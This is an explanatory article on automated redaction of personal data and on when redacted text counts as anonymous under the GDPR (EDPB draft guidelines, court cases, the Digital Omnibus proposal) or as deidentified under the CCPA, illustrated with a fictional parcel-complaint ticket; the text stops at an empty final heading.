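# Automated redaction of personal data under the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act

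## What is automated redaction, and which laws govern it?

Automated redaction uses software to find personal details in text and remove or mask them. A retailer might use it on customer emails before filing them, and a hospital might use it on doctors' notes before giving them to researchers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 both strongly affect the practice. The CCPA was the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States, and California's voters strengthened it in 2020.

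Both laws regulate information about identifiable people and, under certain conditions, stop applying once the information no longer concerns anyone identifiable. Redaction changes the words of a text, but does not settle whether the laws still apply to it. Developers of redaction tools tend to be careful about this distinction. In the model card for Privacy Filter, a free model that marks personal details in text, OpenAI (2026) warns users not to treat the model as a guarantee of anonymisation or compliance.

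Organisations redact because the text they want to keep or study usually contains details they do not need. A support manager who wants to know why parcels go missing does not need the senders' phone numbers. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for call-centre transcripts, court decisions, parole hearings and students' forum posts, and one system that processed more than a billion clinical notes. Both laws also favour redaction. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and the CCPA requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate.

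The use of language models has created new reasons to redact personal data. Organisations now send chat logs and documents to models run by other companies, which may keep some of the data. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of an EU training course, therefore advises organisations to remove or obscure names, addresses and financial details before entering text into a model. Developers also redact their training data. OpenAI uses a tool that detects and masks personal information in this data so that its models are less likely to learn it.

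### From incoming text to redacted copy

Suppose that a parcel company receives this message through its help desk:

> This is Marta Keller, account 4471 9020. I teach cello at the only music school in Brisk Harbour and was in Saturday's paper after the fire. My asthma inhaler was in the parcel you lost.

The company wants to keep the complaint for analysis without Marta's details. Its software passes the message to a detection tool, preferably before any other system stores or indexes it. The tool returns a list of spans, which are stretches of text, each with a start, an end and a label. For this message, it might list a name from character 8 to character 20 and an account number from character 30 to character 39, counting from zero.

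The detection tool itself need not alter anything. A rule in the surrounding software determines what happens to each span, and the rule can differ by label. It might delete account numbers outright, for instance, and send uncertain names to a human reviewer. The commonest choice is probably to mask, which means putting a label where the detail stood:

> This is [NAME], account [ACCOUNT NUMBER]. I teach cello at the only music school in Brisk Harbour and was in Saturday's paper after the fire. My asthma inhaler was in the parcel you lost.

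The software can also use surrogate substitution, which replaces each detail with an invented one of the same type. The message would then open "This is Elena Novak, account 1835 6672" and read like any other complaint. In longer documents, the replacements have to be consistent, or the reader loses track of who did what. Deußer and colleagues describe ANOPPI, a tool for Finnish legal texts, which assigns each person an identifier for that reason.

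The company then stores the redacted copy, shares it or trains a model on it. The original often remains, at least in the help desk's records, and the company may also keep a table that links each replacement to the real detail. Both affect how easily someone could trace the redacted copy back to Marta, though neither is visible in it.

### Three ways to find a personal detail

In the oldest method, pattern matching, a programmer writes rules for the formats of personal details, such as an @ sign between two strings of characters, and may add lists of known first names or towns. A rule for "four digits, a space, four digits" would catch Marta's account number every time, but it would also catch a spare-part number in the same format. No such rule describes what a surname looks like. In its announcement of Privacy Filter, OpenAI says that such rules work well in narrow cases but often miss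 subtler details and struggle with context.

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. People or other models label the personal details in a large body of text, and the classifier learns to predict those labels from the surrounding words. Researchers call this technique named entity recognition. Privacy Filter, a recent example, splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and in a single pass gives each token a probability for each of 33 classes. One class means "not personal". The other 32 combine eight kinds of detail with four positions, since a token can begin a span, continue it, end it or make up the whole of it. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which prevents inconsistencies such as marking the end of a name without a beginning. Users can adjust this step to mask more freely, which raises recall (the share of personal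 details that the tool finds) but tends to lower precision (the share of flagged details that are personal).

A classifier can mark only what its labels describe. Privacy Filter has labels for eight kinds of detail, and users have to train the model further to add another; they cannot simply request it.

An organisation can tell a general language model, in ordinary words, to remove anything that might identify the writer. The model can rewrite a passage as well as mark it, turning "the only music school in Brisk Harbour" into "a school". Deußer and colleagues summarise early studies which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could replace identifying passages and keep the text fluent, but were not reliably consistent or complete. A rewrite can also change the meaning of a complaint. The model has to receive the unredacted text, so if another company hosts the model, the organisation has disclosed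 the details it meant to protect. Small classifiers avoid this more easily because some, such as Privacy Filter, can run on a laptop.

Many systems combine methods. Textwash, an open-source tool in the same survey, uses named entity recognition, pattern matching and a search for near-matches in spelling.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

Marta's name and account number are direct identifiers because each identifies one person by itself. The rest of her message contains indirect identifiers, which researchers also call quasi-identifiers. These identify one person only in combination. Thousands of people teach the cello, but far fewer teach it at the only music school in a particular town, and perhaps just one of those was in Saturday's paper after a fire.

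How much an indirect identifier reveals depends on who is reading. A neighbour might recognise Marta from the school alone, while a stranger would need the newspaper. An employee of the parcel company might need neither, because the company can look up which parcels to Brisk Harbour went missing that week.

Marta's inhaler does little to identify her because asthma is so common. But a reader who worked out who she is would also learn that she has asthma, and both laws treat health information as especially sensitive.

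Redaction tools mainly look for direct identifiers. Privacy Filter's eight labels cover names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The model might mask "Brisk Harbour" as an address, and conceivably "Saturday" as a date, but it has no label for a job, a newspaper story or an illness. This is partly deliberate, since OpenAI trained the model to prioritize personal identifiers and often to keep context not strongly linked to a person. Someone who studies complaints would usually want that context, but it also contains the indirect identifiers.

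### Whom the two laws cover

The GDPR applies to nearly all computerised processing of personal data. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, altering, sharing and erasing data. The main exceptions are purely personal or household activity, police and criminal-justice work, and matters outside EU law. The regulation covers organisations of any size, even a two-person courier firm, and it applies to charities and town councils as well as businesses.

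The GDPR applies to organisations in two main cases. An organisation with an establishment in the EU must follow it when processing personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if the computers are elsewhere. An organisation with no establishment there must follow it when it offers goods or services to people in the EU, free of charge or not, or monitors their behaviour there. The second case depends on where the people are, so an American company that delivers parcels to customers in Portugal must comply even if its help desk is in Ohio. Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority that enforces the regulation.

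The CCPA is narrower. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it covers for-profit companies that do business in California, collect consumers' personal information or have others collect it for them, and determine why and how to process it. A company must also meet one of these thresholds:

- gross revenue of at least $26.625 million in the preceding calendar year;
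- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- earning half or more of its annual revenue from selling or sharing such information.

The revenue figure was $25 million until the end of 2024. The agency must adjust it for inflation in every odd-numbered year, according to the clause reproduced on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, so the next adjustment is due on January 1, 2027.

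The CCPA does not apply to most nonprofits or government agencies, or to some records that other laws already protect. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026) explains that medical records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, may be exempt. A California hospital that redacts its notes may therefore have to look to HIPAA first. The exemption would not apply to a parcel company just because a customer mentioned an inhaler.

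"Consumer" in the CCPA means any California resident, including employees, job applicants and residents who are temporarily out of the state. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, enforces the law by investigating, auditing and fining companies. It announced one such case in November in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Consumers can also complain to the state's Attorney General. They cannot sue over most violations, but they can sue over certain data breaches.

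### Who answers for the redaction

Both laws distinguish the organisation that makes the decisions from the one that works on its instructions. Under the GDPR, the controller decides the purposes and means of processing, and a processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The CCPA's nearest counterparts are the business and the service provider. The CCPA also defines a contractor, to whom a business makes personal information available under a written contract that restricts its use.

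If the parcel company sends its tickets to an outside redaction service, the company is the controller under the GDPR and the service is normally its processor. In California, the company would be a business and the service, with the right contract, would be a service provider. If the service began using the tickets to improve its own product, it would be choosing its own purpose for them, as a controller does under the GDPR. The arrangement is simpler if the company runs an open model on its own machines, because the model's developer never receives the tickets and has no part in processing them.

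### Why "PII" matches neither law

Engineers usually call the information to be redacted "PII", short for personally identifiable information. The GDPR uses the term "personal data", which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The CCPA uses "personal information". The definition in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) covers information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or could reasonably be linked to one, directly or indirectly. That definition uses the phrase "personally identifiable information" only in a category taken from a federal law on education records.

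Redaction tools define PII as a list of types, and a detail counts if it belongs to one of them. The legal definitions instead depend on whether information is connected to a person, so any type of information can qualify. The CCPA's examples include purchase histories, employment information and inferences about someone's preferences, none of which has a label in Privacy Filter.

A tool can mask everything on its list and still leave personal data behind, but it can also mask a good deal that neither law would protect on its own. In OpenAI's demonstration, the tool removes the sender's name and phone number from an email about a product launch, along with the launch date and a project file number. Those last two details seem to concern the project more than any particular person.

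The two legal definitions also differ. California's extends to households but excludes publicly available information, including what a business reasonably believes is lawfully available to the public from widely distributed media. The GDPR's has no such exception, so a fact about Marta remains personal data after a newspaper has printed it.

### One ticket under two laws

If Brisk Harbour is in the EU, the parcel company is a controller under the GDPR whatever its size, because it delivers there, and Marta's original message is clearly personal data. If the town is in California instead, Marta is a consumer under the CCPA if she is a California resident. The company is a business under that law if it meets one of the three thresholds, as a parcel carrier of any significant size probably would.

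In both places the company has masked her name and account number but kept the cello, the school, the fire and the inhaler. Under the GDPR, whether the remaining text is still about an identifiable person depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify her. Under the CCPA, it depends on whether anyone could reasonably link the text to her and on whether the company meets three conditions.

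## When does redacted text stop being personal data under the GDPR?

Redacted text stops being personal data when nobody who might realistically get hold of it could realistically work out who it is about. The GDPR then no longer applies to it, so the holder may keep it indefinitely or publish it without meeting the regulation's requirements. The EU's Court of Justice has been clarifying what counts as realistic since 2016. In July 2026, the EU's data protection authorities published a draft method for applying the Court's case law. By then, EU legislators were already debating a proposal to rewrite the GDPR's definition of personal data.

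### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, a person is identifiable even if someone could identify them only indirectly, for instance through factors specific to their economic, cultural or social identity. Marta's job teaching the cello is one such factor.

Under Article 4(5), data is pseudonymised when nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, and the holder keeps that information separately and protects it. The parcel company's table linking "Elena Novak" to Marta Keller would be such additional information. The company still holds personal data because it can open the table at any time.

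Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR under Recital 26, which is part of the explanatory preamble. The regulation's articles do not define the term. The recital also gives the test for whether a person is identifiable. An assessor has to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, "either by the controller or by another person", given the cost, time and available technology. These include singling out, which means picking one individual out of a group.

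"Another person" is ambiguous. On an absolute reading, data is personal for everyone as long as anyone can identify the individual. On a relative reading, data is personal only for holders who could identify the individual using their own means and any help they could realistically get from others. The difference matters for redaction because the organisation that redacts a text often keeps the original.

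### The Court's cases, from Breyer to SRB

*Breyer v Germany* (2016) concerned German government websites that stored each visitor's dynamic IP address, a number that an internet provider assigns afresh for each connection. Only the provider knew which customer had which number. The Court held that the address could still be personal data for the government if German law gave it a way to obtain the provider's information, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. But a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

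The *Scania* case (2023) concerned vehicle identification numbers, which truck makers must supply to independent repairers and parts dealers. The Court held that such a number, although it describes a truck, becomes personal data for a dealer who can reasonably link it to an owner, and then indirectly for the manufacturer that passes it on. A company that cannot identify anyone may therefore hold personal data if it is likely to give the data to someone who can.

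*OC v Commission* (2024) is the closest of these cases to redaction. The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release about a Greek scientist it accused of misusing a research grant. The release left out her name but gave her gender, nationality and occupation, the approximate size of the grant, and the fact that her father worked at the university concerned. The Court found her identifiable. Because press releases go to journalists, including investigative journalists, the Court considered more than what an average reader could find out.

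*EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, concerned free-text comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had invited the comments. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed the authors' opinions. It also held that pseudonymised data is not personal for everyone in every case, so comments that were personal data for the SRB could be anonymous for Deloitte.

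The SRB had not told the people who commented that Deloitte might receive their comments, and it argued that it had no need to if the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. The Court rejected this argument because the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and at that moment the comments were personal data for the SRB. A parcel company that plans to share redacted tickets would face the same duty, even if the recipient could never identify a customer.

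### Two questions and a point of view

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The guidelines update a 2014 opinion that long served as the main guidance. They do not bind courts and may change before the final version. Controllers that judged a dataset anonymous under the old opinion would not have to repeat the assessment, though the EDPB thinks it good practice to check again periodically.

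The first question is whether the information relates to a person. It can do so by its content, as a medical record does, or by its purpose, as when a tax office uses the value of a house to tax the owner. It can also do so by its effect, as when taxi locations collected to plan better routes also show when a driver is taking a break. This question is rarely difficult for support tickets. Marta's complaint describes her job, her illness and her lost parcel, and it still relates to a person after the company masks her name.

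The harder question is whether that person is identified or identifiable. According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. For example, if many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, a camera operator can pick out that person.

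Whether redacted text is personal data can depend on who holds it, so the assessor has to know whose point of view to take. That depends mainly on who the data is supposed to be anonymous to. If a hospital gives extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, which decides for itself what to do with them, the institute's own means of identifying people count. But if a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf, the retailer's means count for both. The agency is then a processor of personal data even if every name in its copy has been replaced with a meaningless code. Otherwise a controller could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

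### Which means are reasonably likely

Means of identification range from reading the document to running elaborate statistical attacks. They include other people's means if the holder could realistically use them. The EDPB treats a business partner that lacks the skill to re-identify a dataset, but could easily hire someone who has it, as having the means itself. The EDPB also lists unintended recipients who might matter, such as neighbours, rogue employees, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, though an assessor need not consider all of them every time.

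A recipient's contractual promise not to identify anyone can strengthen technical measures if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but it cannot replace them. Many organisations rely on such a promise, and *Breyer* seems to support this, since the Court excluded means of identification that the law prohibits. The EDPB, however, says that a contract is not a prohibition by law, even when it binds both parties, because they can revise or ignore it.

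Even a genuine legal prohibition may not be enough to make data anonymous, because the EDPB assumes that people follow the law only until there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not. In its example, a media company shares data with a public authority and keeps the original records on a server with ageing security. The data is anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law. But hackers have broken into such companies before, and someone who intercepted the shared data could plausibly steal the originals as well and match the two. The data would be personal for those hackers, so the media company decides to improve its security before testing the data again. A parcel company that keeps its original tickets would be in much the same position.

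The EDPB also cautions against relying on the common argument that nobody would be motivated to identify the person, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people also identify others by accident or under outside pressure. A university that studies late deliveries, for example, may have no apparent reason to find out who Marta is, but that is not enough to rely on. The EDPB does allow an assessor to weigh what the identified data would be worth to someone against the cost and risk of identifying it, which is a more objective test. Data can be valuable without being sensitive. An advertiser may pay to know about someone's hobby, though a hobby is hardly sensitive.

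Anonymity can also lapse. Identification tends to get easier as techniques improve and more information becomes available, and a leak can suddenly provide the information needed to identify someone. Once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data is personal again and the controller is accountable for any processing of it. The EDPB therefore recommends a safety margin at the outset.

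AI makes that margin harder to judge. According to the EDPB, most documented techniques already need only modest resources and ordinary computers. Finding and combining the additional information has often been the hard part, and the EDPB expects AI, especially agentic AI, to make this easier too where the sources are public. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks, such as a series of web searches, and researchers have already used it to identify people from redacted text. An assessment that relied on the effort of searching old local newspapers to prevent identification may no longer hold.

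### Three criteria

The EDPB turns all this into a test with three criteria. A dataset that meets all of them is anonymous.

**No Record Isolation** requires that the data contain no unique combination of attributes belonging to one individual. A record here means everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so five tickets from one customer make up one record if a reader can tell they belong together. The more a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique.

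Under the **no linkage** condition, a reader must not be able to connect a record with information about the same person elsewhere. Answers to an opinion survey might meet this condition if they contain no demographic details and the respondents have not recorded them anywhere else. Slightly falsifying the data, as some tools do by shifting dates a few days, is an unreliable defence because it is hard to know how much error would prevent a match.

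**No Inference.** The data must not allow anyone to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if it depends on the data, could affect the person's rights or interests, and could not come from general knowledge. In one example, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal document shows that five of the six engineers form a team that earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, although neither document mentions an individual salary.

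The EDPB offers a formal criterion for whether a conclusion depends on someone's data. Suppose someone reads a set of redacted tickets and concludes that Marta uses an asthma inhaler. If the reader could conclude this equally well from the same set without Marta's ticket, the conclusion must come from knowledge about people in general, and the criterion is not violated. If the reader could conclude it only when her ticket is included, it came from her ticket. Analysts at a hospital or company could make this comparison by redacting the data twice, with and without the person's records, provided that they still have the originals.

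A controller can apply the criteria in two ways. In the simplified approach, the controller ignores differences between possible readers and asks whether identification is possible at all. This is easier, but it may lead the controller to treat anonymous data as personal. In the contextual approach, the controller considers what each relevant reader could realistically do. This follows the legal standard more closely, but the controller may overlook a reader or a source and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. The EDPB suggests that combining the two will often help, for example by starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a problem appears. The simplified approach is a convenience for controllers, not a second legal standard, so a complainant cannot prove that data is personal just by showing that it fails the simplified test.

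### What follows when a criterion fails

Redacted text that fails a criterion is not necessarily personal data. Suppose only one ticket in a collection mentions a parcel with three dents and a missing corner. That record is unique, so it fails No Record Isolation, but a stranger could not tell from the dents who wrote it. The controller then has to examine whether someone could single out the writer using the isolated record, possibly combined with other data.

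When the problem is linkage, the controller combines the linked information and tests the result against the three criteria again. The EDPB gives the example of medical data containing each patient's sex, year of birth and partial postcode. Several people may share that combination, so a match with another dataset does not necessarily identify anyone. But if the other dataset also contains a name or another distinguishing detail, the link identifies the patient. If the controller has used the simplified approach so far, it can still ask whether any relevant reader could really obtain the second dataset.

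### The masked ticket, inside and outside the company

For the parcel company, the masked ticket is plainly personal data. The company has kept the original, and an employee could find it by searching the help desk for "cello", a word the masking left in place. Restricting access to the originals would reduce the risk, and the masked copy might then qualify as pseudonymised, although this is doubtful because a newspaper is enough to identify Marta. For the same reason, deleting the original would not make the copy anonymous.

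Suppose the company gives the ticket to a university researcher who studies complaints independently. The combination of job, school and newspaper story is almost certainly unique, so the ticket fails No Record Isolation. It also fails No Linkage, because the newspaper's website or the school's staff page would probably supply a name. The researcher could then conclude that Marta has asthma. The ticket fails No Inference because this conclusion is specific, affects her interests and appears nowhere else. The ticket is still personal data under the contextual approach, because the researcher needs only a search engine to identify her. The EDPB would probably treat this as a simple case that doesn't require the three criteria, because the ticket has no direct identifiers but clearly contains attributes that identify someone.

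The result could be different if a language model had rewritten the ticket as "A customer complains that the company lost a parcel containing medicine." The researcher has no realistic way to identify Marta from this sentence, so it is probably anonymous for the researcher. It may still be personal data for the company, which could match it to the original if, for example, the rewritten tickets were still in their old order or carried the time of receipt. If the company hired an analytics firm to study the rewritten tickets on its behalf, they would be personal data for that firm whenever they were personal data for the company.

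The researcher's plans also matter. As the EDPB reads *Scania*, data is personal for a holder who is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who can identify the people in it. If the researcher intends to publish the collection, the company also has to consider Marta's neighbours, who might recognise her from the school alone.

### One identifiable record in a large collection

Few organisations assess tickets one at a time, so paragraph 36 of the draft may be the most important one for automated redaction. It covers datasets where anonymisation has worked for some people and not for others. The EDPB would treat a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise the whole dataset would count as containing personal data, unless the controller handles the anonymous and personal data separately.

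This standard is hard to meet at the scale redaction tools work at. If a tool leaves one ticket in a thousand identifiable, the company should expect about ten identifiable tickets out of its 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that no ticket is identifiable, and so that the dataset is anonymous, is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

To separate the two parts, the company would need to know which tickets are identifiable, and a redaction tool does not flag the details it has missed. The company could approximate the separation by sending long or unusual messages to human reviewers, keeping those messages in a restricted store, and releasing only tickets that fit a few common patterns. It could also redact the unusual tickets more heavily than the rest, since the draft does not require equal protection for everyone.

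A correct guess is not always enough to identify someone. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone estimates the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets exactly one right, but this does not count as identification because they cannot tell which one. Marta can still be identified from her ticket, because a reader who finds the newspaper story can check the school, the instrument and the fire against it and be nearly certain who she is.

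### Can free text be anonymous at all?

The draft has no section on free text. Its technical examples mainly concern tables, statistics and location tracks, so anyone applying the criteria to emails or case notes has to adapt them. This omission is unfortunate because lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed for years about whether text can be anonymised at all.

The pessimistic argument starts from the 2014 opinion, which already contained versions of the three criteria. NAV's *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?*, a guide from Norway's Labour and Welfare Administration, illustrates the argument with an experiment that Weitzenboeck and colleagues published in 2022, using 13,759 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In one case, the authorities had refused a British widower a benefit reserved for widows. The researchers first masked names, organisations, places, dates,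 quantities and other direct and indirect identifiers. The remaining text showed that the applicant was a widowed father, probably British, who had sought this benefit at an unknown time. Those details alone would probably not single him out.

The researchers then tried to link the masked text back to its source. The phrase "was advised that an appeal against" occurred in only one of the 13,759 cases. Two shorter phrases, "rejected his claim" and "could not be accepted", each occurred in several cases, but only one case contained both. To prevent such matches, the researchers had to mask every phrase that identified a single document, alone or in combination with others. This left little more than grammatical words and "applicant", "born", "lives" and "law".

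NAV concludes that it is safest to treat redacted text as personal data, whatever an organisation has removed from it, unless the organisation deletes the original. Deletion is often impractical or illegal. A hospital, for example, cannot erase a patient's record in order to share a redacted copy. NAV also notes that Weitzenboeck and colleagues favoured a risk-based reading of the law, under which a theoretical link to a locked-away original would not by itself make the text personal data. NAV wrote before the July 2026 draft, when the EDPB had given no guidance on which reading to prefer.

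The EDPB has now largely adopted the risk-based reading. It uses "anonymisation" for any processing that produces anonymous data, whether or not the original is kept, and a link to the original counts against anonymity only for people who could realistically get access to that original. NAV's advice still seems right for the parcel company, which has the originals, but it now looks too strict for an outside researcher. The court cases are also an unusually hard test, because the court publishes its judgments and anyone can search them for a phrase. Help-desk messages are normally private, although a customer who also posts the complaint on a review site creates a public copy.

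Free text is harder to anonymise than a table because any sentence may reveal something that nobody thought to look for. In a table, an analyst can go column by column, replacing dates of birth with decades and towns with regions. The EDPB's rule of thumb is that re-identification works best on individual records with many detailed attributes, and a long, chatty complaint is such a record. Short or thoroughly rewritten texts can probably be anonymous for outsiders, but a large collection of messages with only the direct identifiers masked almost certainly would not be.

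### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a relative test into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the proposal would add three sentences to Article 4(1). Under the first, information would not become personal data for every organisation merely because one organisation can identify the person. Under the second, it would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use. Under the third, it would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

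Supporters see the amendment mainly as tidying up existing case law. *EU Digital Omnibus*, an analysis contributed to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses it under the heading "Not much new under the sun". The amendment's first two sentences do resemble *EDPS v SRB*. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from the information policy think tank CIPL, recommends putting a relative, context-dependent test into Article 4(1) for practical reasons. In CIPL's view, an overly broad definition does not protect people better and diverts limited compliance resources from the risks that matter to people.

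Under the EDPB's framework, a controller is expected to consider neighbours, journalists and hackers before it shares a file. A two-person courier firm lacks the staff that a large hospital has for this work. The EDPB acknowledges that the contextual approach can be complex. Its simplified approach reduces the work, but a firm that relies on it may end up applying the GDPR to data that is legally anonymous.

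The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected to the amendment in a joint opinion, partly because of how it could affect pseudonymised data. Wiewiórowski warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

This objection is strongest against the third sentence. The authorities accept that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. But under *Scania*, a company that hands data to someone who can identify the people in it is itself handling personal data. The amendment would apparently remove that consequence for a company that cannot identify anyone itself. Such a company could then pass detailed profiles without names to a buyer who can identify the people in them, and have no GDPR obligations to those people. The buyer would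 still have to comply, but the people in the profiles might never learn where the buyer got their data.

Civil society groups oppose the package more broadly. In November 2026 a large coalition called on legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, according to *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel* (2026), a statement by the French human rights league (LDH). Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”* reported that a study for a committee of the Parliament also found that the Commission's changes tend to weaken data protection standards.

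The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, opposed the new definition early on. A draft of 20 February 2026 removed it, according to the IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the current definition as the Court has most recently interpreted it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but was open to addressing the issue another way.

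The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would keep the present definition of personal data and, as White reports, add an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb accused the member states of creating "massive loopholes for AI", but its complaint was about the position's AI provisions, not the definition.

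The European Parliament has not settled its position. Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that members presented a first draft report on 13 July. The draft would strengthen privacy protections and drop some measures meant to ease compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Members then tabled amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 of them on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules.

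Parliament, the Council and the Commission cannot begin final negotiations until Parliament has a position. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reported on 23 November that these negotiations had not started. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to one member expected Parliament's talks to run past February. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. In the meantime, the present definition in Article 4(1), on which the EDPB based its draft, remains in force.

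## When is redacted text deidentified under the CCPA?

Redacted text is deidentified under the CCPA when nobody can reasonably use it to learn about a particular consumer and when the company that holds it has met three conditions. It is then no longer personal information, so consumers have no right to see it, have it deleted or opt out of its sale. Because the three conditions apply to the company, one company's copy of a file may be deidentified while another company's identical copy is not.

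### The definition

Section 1798.140(m) of California's Civil Code defines "deidentified". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) reproduces the section as it stands. The bill, which stalled in August 2026, would have changed only the rules on publicly available information.

The definition first sets a factual standard that the information "cannot reasonably be used to infer information about, or otherwise be linked to," any one consumer. A reader who matches Marta's complaint to the newspaper story has linked it to her. Inference is broader than linking, because the code defines it as deriving information, assumptions or conclusions from any source. If a file shows that all six teachers at a music school complained about stolen parcels, anyone who knows that Marta teaches there can infer that she complained, even without knowing which complaint is hers.

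The business that possesses the information must also:

- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate it with a consumer or household;
- publicly commit to keep and use it in deidentified form and not to try to re-identify it;
- bind all recipients by contract to comply with the same provisions.

Redacted text is therefore deidentified only if it can no longer be linked to a person and the company has made the public commitment. A company that removes every trace of its customers from a set of tickets but never makes the commitment does not hold deidentified information.

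The CCPA requires measures that protect households as well as individuals. "The family in the last house on Pier Road never got its parcel" points to a household, even though it does not reveal which family member complained.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2022) notes that a company can make the public commitment in its privacy policy. The contracts take more work because recipients have to comply with the whole definition. A university that receives deidentified tickets would have to protect them, make its own public commitment and bind anyone it passes them to, although the CCPA does not otherwise apply to most universities.

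A business may try to re-identify the information only to test whether its deidentification works. Without this exception, a company that had promised not to re-identify anyone could not check its own redaction. An early version of the exception appears in a draft by Dan Auerbach of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The law professor Peter Swire (2013) sent the draft to a working group on web tracking. Auerbach recommended that an expert with access to the data try to re-identify people in it. The expert would only need to show how someone could plausibly identify a person by combining the data with other sources, and would not have to name anyone. At the parcel company, a tester who found the newspaper story would have shown that Marta's masked ticket needed more redaction.

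### Where the conditions came from

The three conditions come almost unchanged from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2010 its staff proposed a privacy framework for data that a company could reasonably link to a specific consumer, computer or device. Some commenters objected that technology was making more data linkable, which left companies with less incentive to deidentify it. In response, the FTC's *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2012) specified that data would not count as reasonably linkable if the company took reasonable measures to deidentify it, publicly promised not to re-identify it, and prohibited recipients from trying to do so.

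Regulators can enforce the public promise. The FTC warned that a company that broke its own policy against re-identification could be liable under federal law. It also advised companies to store identifiable and deidentified data separately. California's definition does not mention separate storage, but this would be an obvious measure for a company that keeps its original tickets.

California's first definition of "deidentified", passed in 2018, had four conditions. A business needed technical safeguards against re-identification, internal processes that prohibited it, and processes to prevent accidental release, and it could not try to re-identify the information, with no exception for testing.

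In 2019 business groups sponsored a bill to adopt the FTC's conditions instead. *AB 873* (2019), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the FTC's approach was widely accepted and encouraged sound practice. The EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that the bill would remove critical internal safeguards. Californians for Consumer Privacy, an advocacy group, was willing to follow the FTC's definition more closely but wanted stricter wording. The California Legislature's record for *Assembly Bill No. 873* (2019) shows that the bill failed in committee that July. The following year, voters approved a version of the FTC's conditions as part of Proposition 24, and those conditions took effect in 2023.

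California changed the structure of the FTC's test. The FTC had explained "reasonable measures" as achieving "a reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody could reasonably connect the data with a particular consumer or device. California made the second half of that explanation a separate factual standard and kept reasonable measures as a condition. Under the FTC's approach, justified confidence might be enough even if it later proved wrong. Read literally, California's definition also requires the information itself to meet the standard, so a company that had tested its redaction tool thoroughly could still hold a ticket that is not deidentified.

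### How much is "reasonably"?

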